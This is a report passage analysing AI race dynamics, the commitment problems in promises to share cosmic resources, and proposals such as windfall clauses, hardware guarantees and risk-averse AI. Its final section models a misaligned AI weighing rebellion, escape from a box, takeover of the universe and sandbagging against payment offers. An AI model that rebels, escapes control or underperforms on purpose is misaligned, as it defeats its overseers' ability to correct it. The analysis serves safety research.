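Each extra year raises the linear actor's expected consumption by about 9%, so it never has a reason to stop, even though it will almost certainly destroy itself if it continues long enough. In practice, growth would have to slow as the actor ran out of cosmic resources, and the actor would stop when growth fell below 1% a year. Unlike the other three actors, it would use the AI even at a 2% annual risk.

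A linear leader that cares about the long term is willing to wait for a safer AI, but once waiting no longer improves safety, it will still accept a very large risk. Jones imagines a world where the same number of people are born each year and AI could double their lifespans. The population would eventually double, so a utilitarian who weighted all generations equally would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. The lone leader's rule gives the same limit when the guaranteed share is one half.

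### The unilateralist's curse

If several actors could deploy, the outcome may depend on whichever of them is most optimistic about safety. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that even when everyone wants only the common good, harmful projects go ahead too often if each actor relies on its own judgment.

Suppose ten actors could each deploy an AI that is too dangerous, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging deployment worthwhile. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one deploys. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this with an auction, where the winner may have overpaid, since everyone else valued the item less.

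Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, under which an actor gives weight to what the others would decide. A simple version would require a second actor to agree before anyone deployed. At least two of the ten would then have to make the same mistake, which lowers the chance of a wrongful deployment from 40% to 9%. This works only if their mistakes are fairly independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed safety test, they could all approve the deployment together.

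*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that history does not support the principle, as Bostrom and his co-authors concede. That is a good reason to doubt the principle for ordinary projects. But history is weaker evidence about a deployment that might kill everyone, because it includes only gambles that humanity survived.

The curse also makes it riskier for a careful leader to wait. Suppose the leader needs time to cut its catastrophe risk from 20% to 5%, and each rival has a 5% chance of deploying by mistake in that time. With three rivals, the chance that at least one deploys is 14%, so a linear leader waits. With four, it is 19%, above the limit of 16%, so the leader deploys now, even though it would have preferred to reduce its own risk first.

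Conformity would restrain a linear leader less than it restrains altruists. Comparing estimates with its rivals might correct the leader's view of the risk. But if it has been offered only a tenth of the cosmos, it prefers to deploy at any risk below 90%. It might agree with the other nine actors that the risk is 30% and still deploy, because its goals differ from theirs.

### Who bears the risk

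Everyone on Earth would bear the risk of a deployment that only the leader had chosen. Suppose the leader turns down a guaranteed 40% share and deploys alone at a 20% risk of catastrophe. Its expected share doubles from 0.40 to 0.80. Everyone else loses a guaranteed 60%, which could have given satiable people almost everything they wanted. They now face a 20% chance of death and, if they survive, get whatever the leader decides to leave them.

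Bostrom's 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die. The comparison is reasonable if the people who take the risk also get the longer lives. But patients normally choose their own operations, and a leader with total control would not have to share the benefits. Even people who were sure to benefit would disagree about timing, because, as Bostrom notes, the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people.

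In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, worries about being killed by AI before turning 65. Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people and says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. His paper gives even less support to a leader acting alone for its own values.

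A patient leader's delay would also harm people who had not agreed to it. About 170,000 people die every day, so 1.8 billion would die during a 29-year wait, and a safe AI might have saved many of them. A leader that cares only about its share of the cosmos would give those deaths no more weight than deaths in a catastrophe. Bostrom warns that a single dominant actor could also postpone a launch indefinitely, because there may always be a reason not to launch today.

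### Would sabotage deter the leader?

People who reject the risk might try to stop the leader by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival project that threatens to dominate them or escape human control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would first spy on the project and then secretly interfere with it, perhaps by corrupting its training data. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, missile strikes on datacentres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

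Hendrycks and his co-authors think that sabotage would be relatively easy. Datacentres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as normal and push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and insiders could still attack the datacentre. They therefore expect a standoff in which no state dares to finish such a project.

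A linear leader would care far more about threats to its chance of winning than about threats to destroy everything it owns on Earth after it wins. The Sun is one of at least 10²¹ stars within reach, so losing even the whole solar system would deprive the leader of only about 10⁻²¹ of what it stands to gain. If a threat lowered its chance of winning by one percentage point, the expected loss at a 20% catastrophe risk would be 0.8% of the cosmos, or 160 million galaxies.

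A threat to bomb the leader's cities would therefore deter it only if the bombing would also reduce its chance of winning, for example by killing its engineers or cutting off its supply of chips. Most people are easier to deter. Someone whose values are nine tenths satiable and one tenth linear would lose most of what they care about if they died, no matter how many galaxies their side later won.

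Let d be the chance that sabotage stops the project for good. Deploying is worth (1 − c)(1 − d), and the leader holds back if its guaranteed share is larger. At a 20% catastrophe risk, d must be at least the following values for the leader to hold back.

| Guaranteed share | Chance of sabotage needed to stop the leader |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 75% | 6% |

Deterrence therefore works much better alongside a generous offer. If the leader would get only a tenth of the resources by holding back, its enemies must be almost certain to stop it. The standoff that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe might stop a linear leader, but only if sabotage is as easy as they think.

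Sabotage might also just delay the project. A linear leader loses almost nothing from a two-year delay unless a rival overtakes it. If the sabotage delayed every project equally, the leader could use the extra time for safety research, and everyone might be better off. But the leader would still intend to deploy, so the saboteurs would have to be ready to attack again.

The threat of sabotage can also make the leader hurry. Suppose saboteurs have a 10% chance of stopping the leader if it deploys now and a 30% chance if it waits for the risk to fall from 20% to 5%. Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 0.80, or 0.72, and waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67, so the leader deploys the more dangerous AI. To avoid this, rivals would have to leave a paused project alone and attack only if it moved towards deployment. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest using that threat to demand inspections, which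 could help rivals tell whether the project had paused.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a mistake even for a state that expects to win. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of the system would be disastrous, and an AI that improved quickly enough to provide such an advantage would be especially hard to control. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's government.

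Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a coordination game they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability q, it expects 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so it should hold back if q is above one in nine. Even imperfect inspections could give it that much confidence.

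They assume that states care above all about survival. A linear leader would value the outcomes differently. If both sides hold back and it is sure of half the cosmos, its payoff is 0.50. If it deploys alone at a 20% risk of catastrophe, its expected payoff is 0.80. Even with perfect proof that its rival had stopped, it would still deploy eventually, though it might spend longer on safety first because it would no longer fear being overtaken.

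The three dangers could still change the leader's decision, because each makes total control less likely. Suppose the leader has a 70% chance of avoiding an attack that would stop it, an 80% chance of keeping control of its AI and, if both go well, a 60% chance of remaining in charge at home. Its overall chance of total control is then about 34%, so it would accept a guaranteed 40% of cosmic resources but still refuse a guaranteed 10%.

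A power struggle at home may be the easiest danger for a leader to overlook. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) warns that a corrupt official, a coup or a hack could turn the United States into an autocracy. The president who approves an AI project may not end up controlling it. For a linear actor, losing power to a colleague with different goals is as bad as losing it to a foreign rival.

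Katzke and Futerman think that a treaty against building superintelligence would need little enforcement, because states would understand that racing could lead to war. But a linear leader would comply only if it believed that it would probably lose by breaking the treaty. Its rivals would have to be able to discover its superintelligence project in time and stop it. Today they could probably discover it, because it would need huge datacentres that satellites can see. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that detection would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips. If the leader could hide its project completely, sabotage would no longer be a threat, and the leader would again refuse a 40% share at any catastrophe risk below 60%.

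## Can a promise to share an advanced AI be believed?

So far, this report has assumed that any actor who accepts a share will receive it. In a real race, the leading developer would probably ask its rivals to stop and promise them a share of what it will control after winning, but by then nobody may be able to make it keep that promise.

### How doubt changes an offer

Trust, q, is the probability that the recipient gives to the promiser keeping its word. If a broken promise leaves the recipient with nothing, a linear actor values a promised share s at qs. It gives up racing only if

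qs ≥ (1 − c)p.

With even odds of winning and a 20% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.40. The table shows the smallest promise that a linear actor would then accept, and the smallest that the satiable actor from the earlier tables would.

| Trust | Share a linear actor needs | Share a satiable actor needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 1% |
| 80% | 50% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 80% | 3.2% |
| 41% | 98% | 7.4% |
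| Below 40% | no offer works | no offer works |

Neither actor accepts any offer when its trust in the promise is below 40%, because even a promise of the whole cosmos is then worth less to it than racing. When trust is slightly above 40%, an actor that gets 99% of its value from a tenth of the cosmos accepts a promised tenth, while a linear actor still wants nearly everything.

The promiser can't always make up for low trust by offering more, because it must also prefer the deal to racing. If both sides value resources linearly and have even odds of winning, a promiser that intends to honor the deal will keep at least 40% and offer at most 60%. Its rival accepts that offer only if its trust is at least two thirds. A deal requires more trust when the race is safer. At a catastrophe risk of 5%, the promiser can offer at most 52.5%, and the rival's trust has to be at least 90%.

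The recipient needs less trust if it shares some of the promiser's values. If it thinks the promiser's future would be half as good as its own, a broken promise still leaves it with 0.5. Accepting is then worth 0.5 + 0.5qs, where q is the recipient's trust that the promise will be kept and s is the share promised. Racing is worth 0.60, so the recipient accepts if qs is at least 0.20. For example, it would accept a promise of half the cosmos if its trust were at least 40%.

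### The winner's temptation

Suppose an actor promises its rival 40% of cosmic resources and then wins. If the winner has linear values, keeping the promise means giving up eight billion galaxies, or 40% of everything it values. A satiable winner would lose less than a trillionth of its utility by keeping the same promise, and could hand over nine tenths of the resources and still lose less than 1%. Linear values therefore increase how much an actor must offer to reach a deal, and also make its promise to hand over that share less believable.

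Promising a larger share gives a rival more to gain, but it also makes the promise more tempting to break. Suppose the winner values resources linearly but also cares to some degree about keeping its word. Its rival thinks this concern could be worth anything from nothing to as much as total control, with every value equally likely. The winner will keep its promise if the concern is worth more to it than the share s it owes, so the rival sees a 1 − s chance of receiving that share. A promise of 40% has a 60% chance of being kept, so it is worth 0.24 of total control to the rival. A promise of 80% has only a 20% chance and is worth 0.16. The best promise is one half, which is worth 0.25, less than the 0.40 the rival expects from racing. No promise would work unless the risk of catastrophe were at least 50%.

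A winner with square-root utility would do better. It could promise two thirds, worth 0.38 to the rival, so the promise would only just fail. A satiable winner could promise half, and the rival would be almost certain to get it.

*War as a Commitment Problem*, by the political scientist Robert Powell (2006), explains how such promises fail in international politics. Suppose a bargainer is weak now but growing stronger. To avoid a war, it must promise its temporarily strong adversary at least as much as the adversary could secure by fighting today. Once it has become stronger, it may want to break that promise, and if the shift in power is large and fast enough, it will. The adversary foresees this and fights while it still can. This can happen even if both sides agree on their odds of winning and know everything about each other.

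Powell argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are also commitment problems, because rivals could settle them by drawing lots if each trusted the other to accept the result.

The usual solution is for the rising side to compensate its rival in advance, but that is nearly impossible when they are competing for the cosmos. Suppose the rival expects to get 40% of cosmic resources by racing now, but could extract only 5% by threatening to cause damage after the leader's victory. The leader would have to hand over the missing 35% before it had won. Even the whole solar system would be worth almost nothing to a linear rival compared with that share. A satiable rival is easier to compensate in advance, because money, land or medicine might already give it much of what it wants.

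In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a milder version of this problem, which is how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as states. Besides the shift in power, they worry about a "type shift", in which the people in charge are replaced or change their aims. An adversary could therefore doubt the promise even if it fully believed today's leaders.

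Suppose the recipient thinks there is a 2% chance each year that the promiser will break the deal. If it expects a 40% share from racing, it should accept a promised 60% only if it can secure that share within about 20 years. By then, the chance that the deal still holds will have fallen to about two thirds, making the promise worth only about 40%. To secure its share, the recipient would need ships or defences that the promiser could not easily destroy, but it would not need to have settled its galaxies. Patell and Guest likewise point out that restraint may need to last only until the adversary catches up or the strategic situation changes.

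### Penalties that a winner would notice

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a research agenda from 2020, distinguishes two ways of making a promise binding. A soft commitment device changes the promiser's incentives, for example by adding a penalty for breaking the promise. A hard device removes the option of breaking it, as when an army burns its boats so that it can't retreat.

Suppose the winner has promised to share a fraction s of the resources, and let x be the chance that it loses everything if it breaks the promise. For a linear winner, keeping the promise is worth 1 − s and breaking it is worth 1 − x, so it keeps the promise only if x is at least s. To enforce a promise of 40%, outsiders would need at least a 40% chance of taking everything from the winner. A one-in-a-million chance could deter a satiable winner that would still have 60% after sharing.

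Most diplomatic penalties are much too weak to make a promise to share an advanced AI believable. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments normally punish cheating in later dealings, but a state with total control would no longer need their cooperation.

Making large sacrifices in advance to show goodwill doesn't make the promise believable either. A state that plans to seize everything gains even more from its rivals' patience than an honest state does, so it would be willing to sacrifice at least as much.

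A deposit held by someone else is more promising, because the actor who made the promise loses it only by cheating. Tan suggests that AI developers post collateral before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In his two-player model, the collateral must be twice one player's loss from a catastrophe to remove the incentive to deploy too early. He concedes that nobody could post that much against extinction, although smaller deposits might discourage less serious accidents. Even a deposit of all the money on Earth would not deter a linear actor, who would give it up for a slightly better chance of controlling the galaxies.

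Computer chips would make a better deposit because the promiser might need them to win. Patell and Guest imagine the United States keeping many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and using them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. An aggressive winner might try to recapture the chips, but it would have to strike the host and its adversary at once, which is harder than striking the adversary alone.

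This deposit could restrain a linear promiser as long as losing the chips would create a large enough risk of losing control. Once the promiser had built enough chips elsewhere, the deposit would no longer restrain it, so the recipient would have to secure its share before then.

### Taking the choice away from the winner

If the leader handed over its rival's share early, it couldn't withhold that share after winning. Nobody can hand over galaxies today, but the leader could give its rival copies of its AI, the chips to run them and eventually the means to settle space. The rival could then use these to win the race itself. After an early transfer, the leader, rather than the rival, would therefore have to fear betrayal, unless both sides were also bound in some other way.

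Joint control would prevent either side from acting alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces agreed rules. The chips would accept new rules only if all or a large majority of member states had signed them cryptographically. A state that wanted to leave would have to build chips without the mechanism, which would give the others time to react. States could also have the power to disable each other's chips, or the chips could block a new model from running until its owner had shared it with the other members. Aarne and Petrie think automatic sharing would be technically difficult without a trusted third party.

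The members would also have to trust the chips. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a state could hide a similar flaw in a chip's design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply one of a device's two processors, and the device would lock itself if the two outputs differed. Inspectors could also take apart one chip in every thousand. If a state supplied 1,000 compromised chips, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

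If getting caught meant losing everything, those odds would be just good enough to hold a linear state to a promise of 60%. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model. Inspectors would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding that device. Random checks are therefore much better at preventing a large secret training project than at keeping a finished AI under joint control.

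Another solution is to build the division into the AI's goals, so that the AI carries out the deal. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) presents a jointly owned AI as an alternative to an arms race between two nations, provided they can agree on what it should do. Agreeing may be hard even if they start with equal weight. When the owners have different beliefs, the most efficient policy gives more weight over time to the owner whose predictions turn out to be right. If one nation gave an event a 70% chance and the other gave it 30%, the AI would weight their interests 70 to 30 after the event happened. Both might accept this in advance because each expects to be right, but the one that turned out to be wrong would then want to change the AI.

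The AI would therefore have to resist its owners' attempts to change the deal. Patell and Guest think this kind of guarantee would completely reassure an adversary, but they describe several obstacles. Developers still can't make AI systems reliably refuse forbidden requests. An adversary would have to check the AI systems it knew about and be confident that there were no secret ones. An AI that refused to help with an attack might still invent technology that its owner could use for one. It might also help build a successor without the same restrictions, so each generation would have to pass the restrictions on to the next. If the developers had made a mistake in the AI's goals, its resistance to change could prevent them from correcting the mistake.

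### Inspections and AI-enforced contracts

Verification prevents secret cheating, which is useful while the other side can still respond. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on why verification is hard for some technologies. Inspectors need more access when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Both conditions are likely to be true of AI.

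If an inspector finds a broken promise before anyone has won, the recipient can start racing again, but after that the inspector can only confirm that the winner cheated. Tan expects inspections to calm the early part of a race but make its end more dangerous, because a state that sees its rival about to finish may rush to deploy an unsafe AI. He therefore recommends combining inspections with a promise to share the prize, but that promise would need some other means of enforcement.

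Superintelligent AI might eventually make such a promise believable. Forethought thinks it could enable "iron-clad contracts" between people who do not trust each other. These would help two parties divide resources they already controlled, but they are less useful in a race to build the first superintelligence, because the technology to enforce them would not exist until someone had won. If the winner alone controls the AI that enforces the contract, it can tell the AI to stop enforcing it. To prevent this, both sides would have to give that AI authority over themselves before either had won.

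The ability to make binding promises can also be dangerous, because it lets a party make binding threats. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gave her some of his resources. Even if Bob hands them over and no animals suffer, he may wish that Alice had never existed. A system for enforcing contracts between rivals would therefore also need rules about which commitments not to enforce.

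### Windfall clauses and prize-sharing

Rivals could also promise, before they know who will win, to share the prize. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would commit to donating much of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams neglect safety to get ahead. The clause reduces the difference between winning and losing, so the teams have less reason to take risks.

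Let τ be the fraction of the prize that the winner donates. Let d measure how much the companies dislike the way the donation is spent, from 0 if it is as good as keeping the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The clause changes the enmity between the companies, e, to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If d is below 1 and the winner donates everything, enmity falls to zero and the companies take every precaution. In the main example, two companies have an enmity of 0.5, and skill matters twice as much as full safety precautions. Both gain from pledging everything if d is at most about 0.4.

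Linear companies with an enmity of 1 might accept an even less attractive clause because their race is so dangerous. When skill matters as much as safety precautions (μ = 1) and everyone's capabilities are public, each of two such companies expects only a sixth of the prize on average, so each would gain by pledging everything to a cause it valued only a fifth as much as its own plans.

But if d is 1, the formula leaves enmity unchanged, however much the companies pledge. Two linear actors that see no worth in the usual charitable causes would therefore gain nothing from such a clause. They would have to promise the money to each other. An equal split would eliminate the risk of disaster. If the winner instead gave the loser a third of the prize, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5, the average risk would fall from 67% to 42%, and each company's expected share would rise from 17% to 29%.

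Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs. They find that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, and conclude that an early pledge is credible. This shows only that the pledge could survive until someone won. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might gain enough power to disrupt legal proceedings. A court could not make the winner pay if the winner controlled the court.

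Tan calculates how much of the prize two states would have to share to stop either from deploying too early. If deployment costs I, the AI has a probability c of causing a catastrophe, and the catastrophe would cost each state D, the follower's share must be at least

S* = cD / (I + 2cD).

In the earlier example, deployment cost 8 and carried a 20% risk of a catastrophe that would have cost each state 100. The required share is then 42%. With this share, the states rush to deploy only if the prize is larger than 60, up from 10 without sharing. At 60, deployment also stops being harmful to the two states combined.

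The required share is always below one half, but it approaches one half as the cost of deployment becomes small compared with the expected loss. That cost is negligible to a linear actor competing for cosmic resources, so the winner would have to promise almost exactly half. Tan proposes a treaty to redistribute the gains afterwards. But in his model the winner would also dominate its rival economically, militarily and politically, with no explanation of who would then enforce the treaty.

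### Why sharing technology can work better than paying

A leader has more reason to keep a promise if its rival could still catch up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses this idea in a model of two states that make AI discoveries one at a time. The race ends when one discovery turns out to be transformative AI. Until then, any research may cause an accident that harms both states.

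The leader could pay the other state not to do research. But the leader would keep making discoveries, and its lead would grow until the other state was no longer a threat and the leader had no reason to keep paying. Foreseeing this, the other state would plan to start racing just before that point. The leader would foresee that too and stop paying earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier date, so the deal can fail from the start. A single large payment at the start also fails, because the other state can take the money and race anyway.

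Sharing technology avoids this problem. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the other state an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the other state starts doing research, both go back to racing. The leader keeps sharing because the other state is always close enough to make a renewed race a serious threat.

A sharing deal works only if the leader's advantage is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the other state would rather try to overtake it. If the leader is three or more ahead, it would rather stop sharing. Higher stakes can make a deal easier, because a leader that fears losing will share even when it is further ahead. In the same example, if the penalty for losing is cut from 4 to 1, the leader won't share, however far ahead it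 is.

A deal can sometimes hold without good inspections, because the other state might decide that secret research offered too small a chance of winning to justify the expense and the risk of accidents.

This solution is poorly suited to a linear laggard. The leader never shares the final discovery, so the other state accepts certain defeat in exchange for useful technology along the way. Medicine and economic growth might satisfy many governments, but an actor that wants galaxies would be giving up its whole chance of getting them. To win it over, the leader would also have to promise it a share of the cosmos and keep it strong enough to enforce that promise. By the earlier rule, a promise of 40% requires the laggard to have at least a 40% chance of defeating a leader that cheats, and allowing this would leave the leader with almost no lead.

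Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed only a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Several countries objected that might soon have built their own, and the final treaty also promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Some scholars doubt that the treaty was such an exchange, and there is evidence that civilian assistance has helped some countries seek weapons. Still, the promise to share has lasted for decades. No nuclear power has gained total control in that time, and many of the countries that gave up weapons could still build them if the deal collapsed.

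### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

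The Soviet Union would have had to open itself to inspection and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. When the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on the American plan in December, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

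Baruch's plan would have created joint control, the right kind of remedy for a commitment problem, but it relied on trust during the dangerous transition. The Soviet government also had good odds of building its own bomb, so it would have needed a very believable promise to prefer sharing to racing. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar solution for AI, in which countries would concentrate all frontier development in one shared project, though they call this a significant political ask. The chips they describe could help with the transition by verifying that nobody was developing frontier AI outside the project, which would have been much harder for atomic research in 1946.

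### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The promise is easiest to keep in the cases it covers, because if a rival really shares OpenAI's values, v is close to 1 and even a linear actor would lose little by letting it win. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and the Charter contains no penalty for deciding wrongly. A competitor that wanted to slow down would have to guess whether OpenAI would consider it sufficiently aligned. The clause might therefore reassure people who already trust OpenAI, but it gives others little reassurance.

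OpenAI also made a promise that resembled a windfall clause. When it created a profit-making company in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above the limits going to its nonprofit parent. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the limits no longer made sense in "a world of many great AGI companies". A restructuring in October 2025 removed them and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company, with a right to more shares if the company's value rose enough. The nonprofit now benefits from ordinary profits too, but it no longer has a claim to everything above a limit, which could have been most of an enormous windfall.

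OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company, but it dropped that part of the change after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general had influence because OpenAI was still an ordinary company subject to their states' laws. The episode suggests that a promise to share can weaken well before anyone wins, and that courts and officials can protect part of it while they still have power over whoever made it.

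In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh list OpenAI's Sam Altman among the leaders who soon supported the idea. A company that slows down alongside its competitors gives up much less than the Charter requires, because it keeps its chance of winning.

### Amodei's offer to rival states

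In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by restricting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority while offering the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology.

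Restricting a rival's chips makes a modest offer more attractive to it. If the rival's chance of winning falls from 50% to 10%, and the race still carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, racing gives it an expected 8% of the resources. A linear rival would then accept a promised 20% share if it thought the promise had a 40% chance of being kept. But the same restrictions weaken the coalition's reason to hand over that share, as a growing gap does in Stafford and Trager's model, so the rival would be relying on the goodwill of countries with overwhelming military power.

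The offer also consists mainly of medicine, prosperity and security. A government that wanted these for its people might get nearly everything it cared about, so it could accept if its trust in the promise were only slightly greater than the value it placed on racing. A linear government would want to know what share of the galaxies it would control. Amodei did not propose a share, or any way for the recipients to enforce the bargain.

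He maintained part of the offer in January 2025, when he argued for stricter controls on chip exports to China. He wrote that the controls were meant to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should still be able to benefit from AI. He also thought a temporary American lead might become lasting. A lasting lead would make the benefits more valuable but leave China less able to insist on receiving them.

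The pacing he called for in September 2026 is easier to agree on because nobody has to trust a future winner. Each developer can watch whether the others slow down, and speed up again if they do not. But pacing does not settle how the eventual winner would treat everyone else, so rivals that paused together would still have to agree on that before one of them pulled decisively ahead.

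## What changes when the linear actor is a misaligned AI?

The rival that refuses a share may be an AI instead of a state or a company. Researchers call an AI misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned AI strong enough to threaten humanity would also choose between a safe share of resources and a gamble on total control. But because developers train the AI, they might be able to change how much it values each additional unit of resources before it faces that choice, which nobody can do with a rival state.

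In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill recommend that AI companies try making their AIs risk-averse. An AI with steeply diminishing returns to resources might prefer earning a modest wage to rebelling, even if the rest of its training had gone wrong.

### What a linear AI would charge

The AI in the earlier example wants as many paperclips as possible. If it started making them openly, its developers would soon retrain it or shut it down. Rebellion is therefore its only chance of making many paperclips, and the AI would lose little if the rebellion failed. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that developers pay AIs for their work and, after some safety checks, let them spend the money as they like. An AI that rebelled and failed would then lose its future pay.

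A linear AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half of it in exchange for not trying, which is far too much to give. Meeting that demand would turn most of the universe into paperclips, and an AI with that many resources might soon be able to seize the rest. The AI might also not believe the offer, in which case the offer would achieve nothing.

Developers would have to offer the AI a lot even for small favours. Suppose they want it to settle a technical question about safety, and the answer would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. The AI then has a reason to fail on purpose (sandbagging). To make an honest effort worthwhile for the AI, the developers would have to promise it almost 2% of the universe, or nearly 400 million galaxies.

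### How $394 could be enough

The proposed remedy, making AIs risk-averse, is older than the current generation of AI. *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk by Salamon based on joint work with Carl Shulman, imagines an AI confined to a box that thinks it has an 80% chance of escaping. A linear AI would want more than 80% of everything in exchange for staying, while a sufficiently risk-averse AI might stay for very little.

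Thornley and MacAskill recommend a particular kind of risk aversion, called constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Its utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth, including the present value of its future pay. The coefficient α measures how sharply the curve bends. It equals −u″(w)/u′(w), and "constant" means that this ratio is the same at every level of wealth. The satiable actor in the earlier tables has a curve of this kind, but with wealth measured in shares of the cosmos instead of dollars.

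Their main example sets α at 0.01 per dollar. The AI has a 50% chance of rebelling successfully and ends up with nothing if it fails. Success would bring such enormous wealth that its utility is practically 1, so rebellion is worth 0.5. If the AI cooperates, it sees a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise to pay it x dollars, and a 49% chance that they will pay nothing. Cooperation is therefore better when

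0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This requires e^(−0.01x) to be less than 1/51, so x has to be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393. An offer of $394 is enough.

More generally, if q is the AI's trust in the promise and p is its chance of a successful rebellion, the payment has to be more than

(1/α) × ln[q/(q − p)].

The table gives the offers needed when p is 50%, with dollar amounts rounded up. The linear AI's share follows from the earlier rule for trust.

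| Trust in the promise | Share a linear AI needs | Payment at α = 0.01 | Payment at α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 51% | $71 | $710,000 |
| 90% | 56% | $82 | $820,000 |
| 60% | 83% | $180 | $1.8 million |
| 51% | 98% | $394 | $3.94 million |
| 50% or less | no offer works | no offer works | no offer works |

As with the satiable actor earlier, a small offer is enough once trust is slightly above the minimum. Small payments should also be easier to trust, because developers can build up a long record of paying hundreds of dollars but not of giving away half the universe.

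If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day, roughly 0.1% of what leading AI companies charge for the same output. The price of an honest effort on the safety question falls from almost 2% of the universe to $1.99.

Thornley and MacAskill advise paying tens or even thousands of times the minimum, because developers may have misjudged the AI and because AIs may deserve moral consideration. They also advise paying every running copy, since a copy may not care about money that goes to the others. Paying a million copies 10 cents a day each would cost $100,000 a day.

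The payments might help an AI rebel, but sums this small would add little to the power it already had. Thornley and MacAskill compare the developers to a dictator who gives his generals expensive wine. The generals already command armies, so the wine hardly helps them stage a coup, and it may make them less inclined to try.

### How much risk aversion is enough?

The AI could be much closer to linear and still be affordable. With an α of 0.000001, it is almost risk-neutral about small sums, valuing an even chance of $2,001 about as highly as a certain $1,000. But in the main example it would give up its chance at the universe for $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think a superintelligent worker would earn its employer much more than that. Paying a million copies would cost $1 billion a day, so developers might have to run fewer of them or postpone some of the pay.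 At an α of one in a trillion, the AI would require $3.9 trillion, and the advantage over a linear AI starts to disappear.

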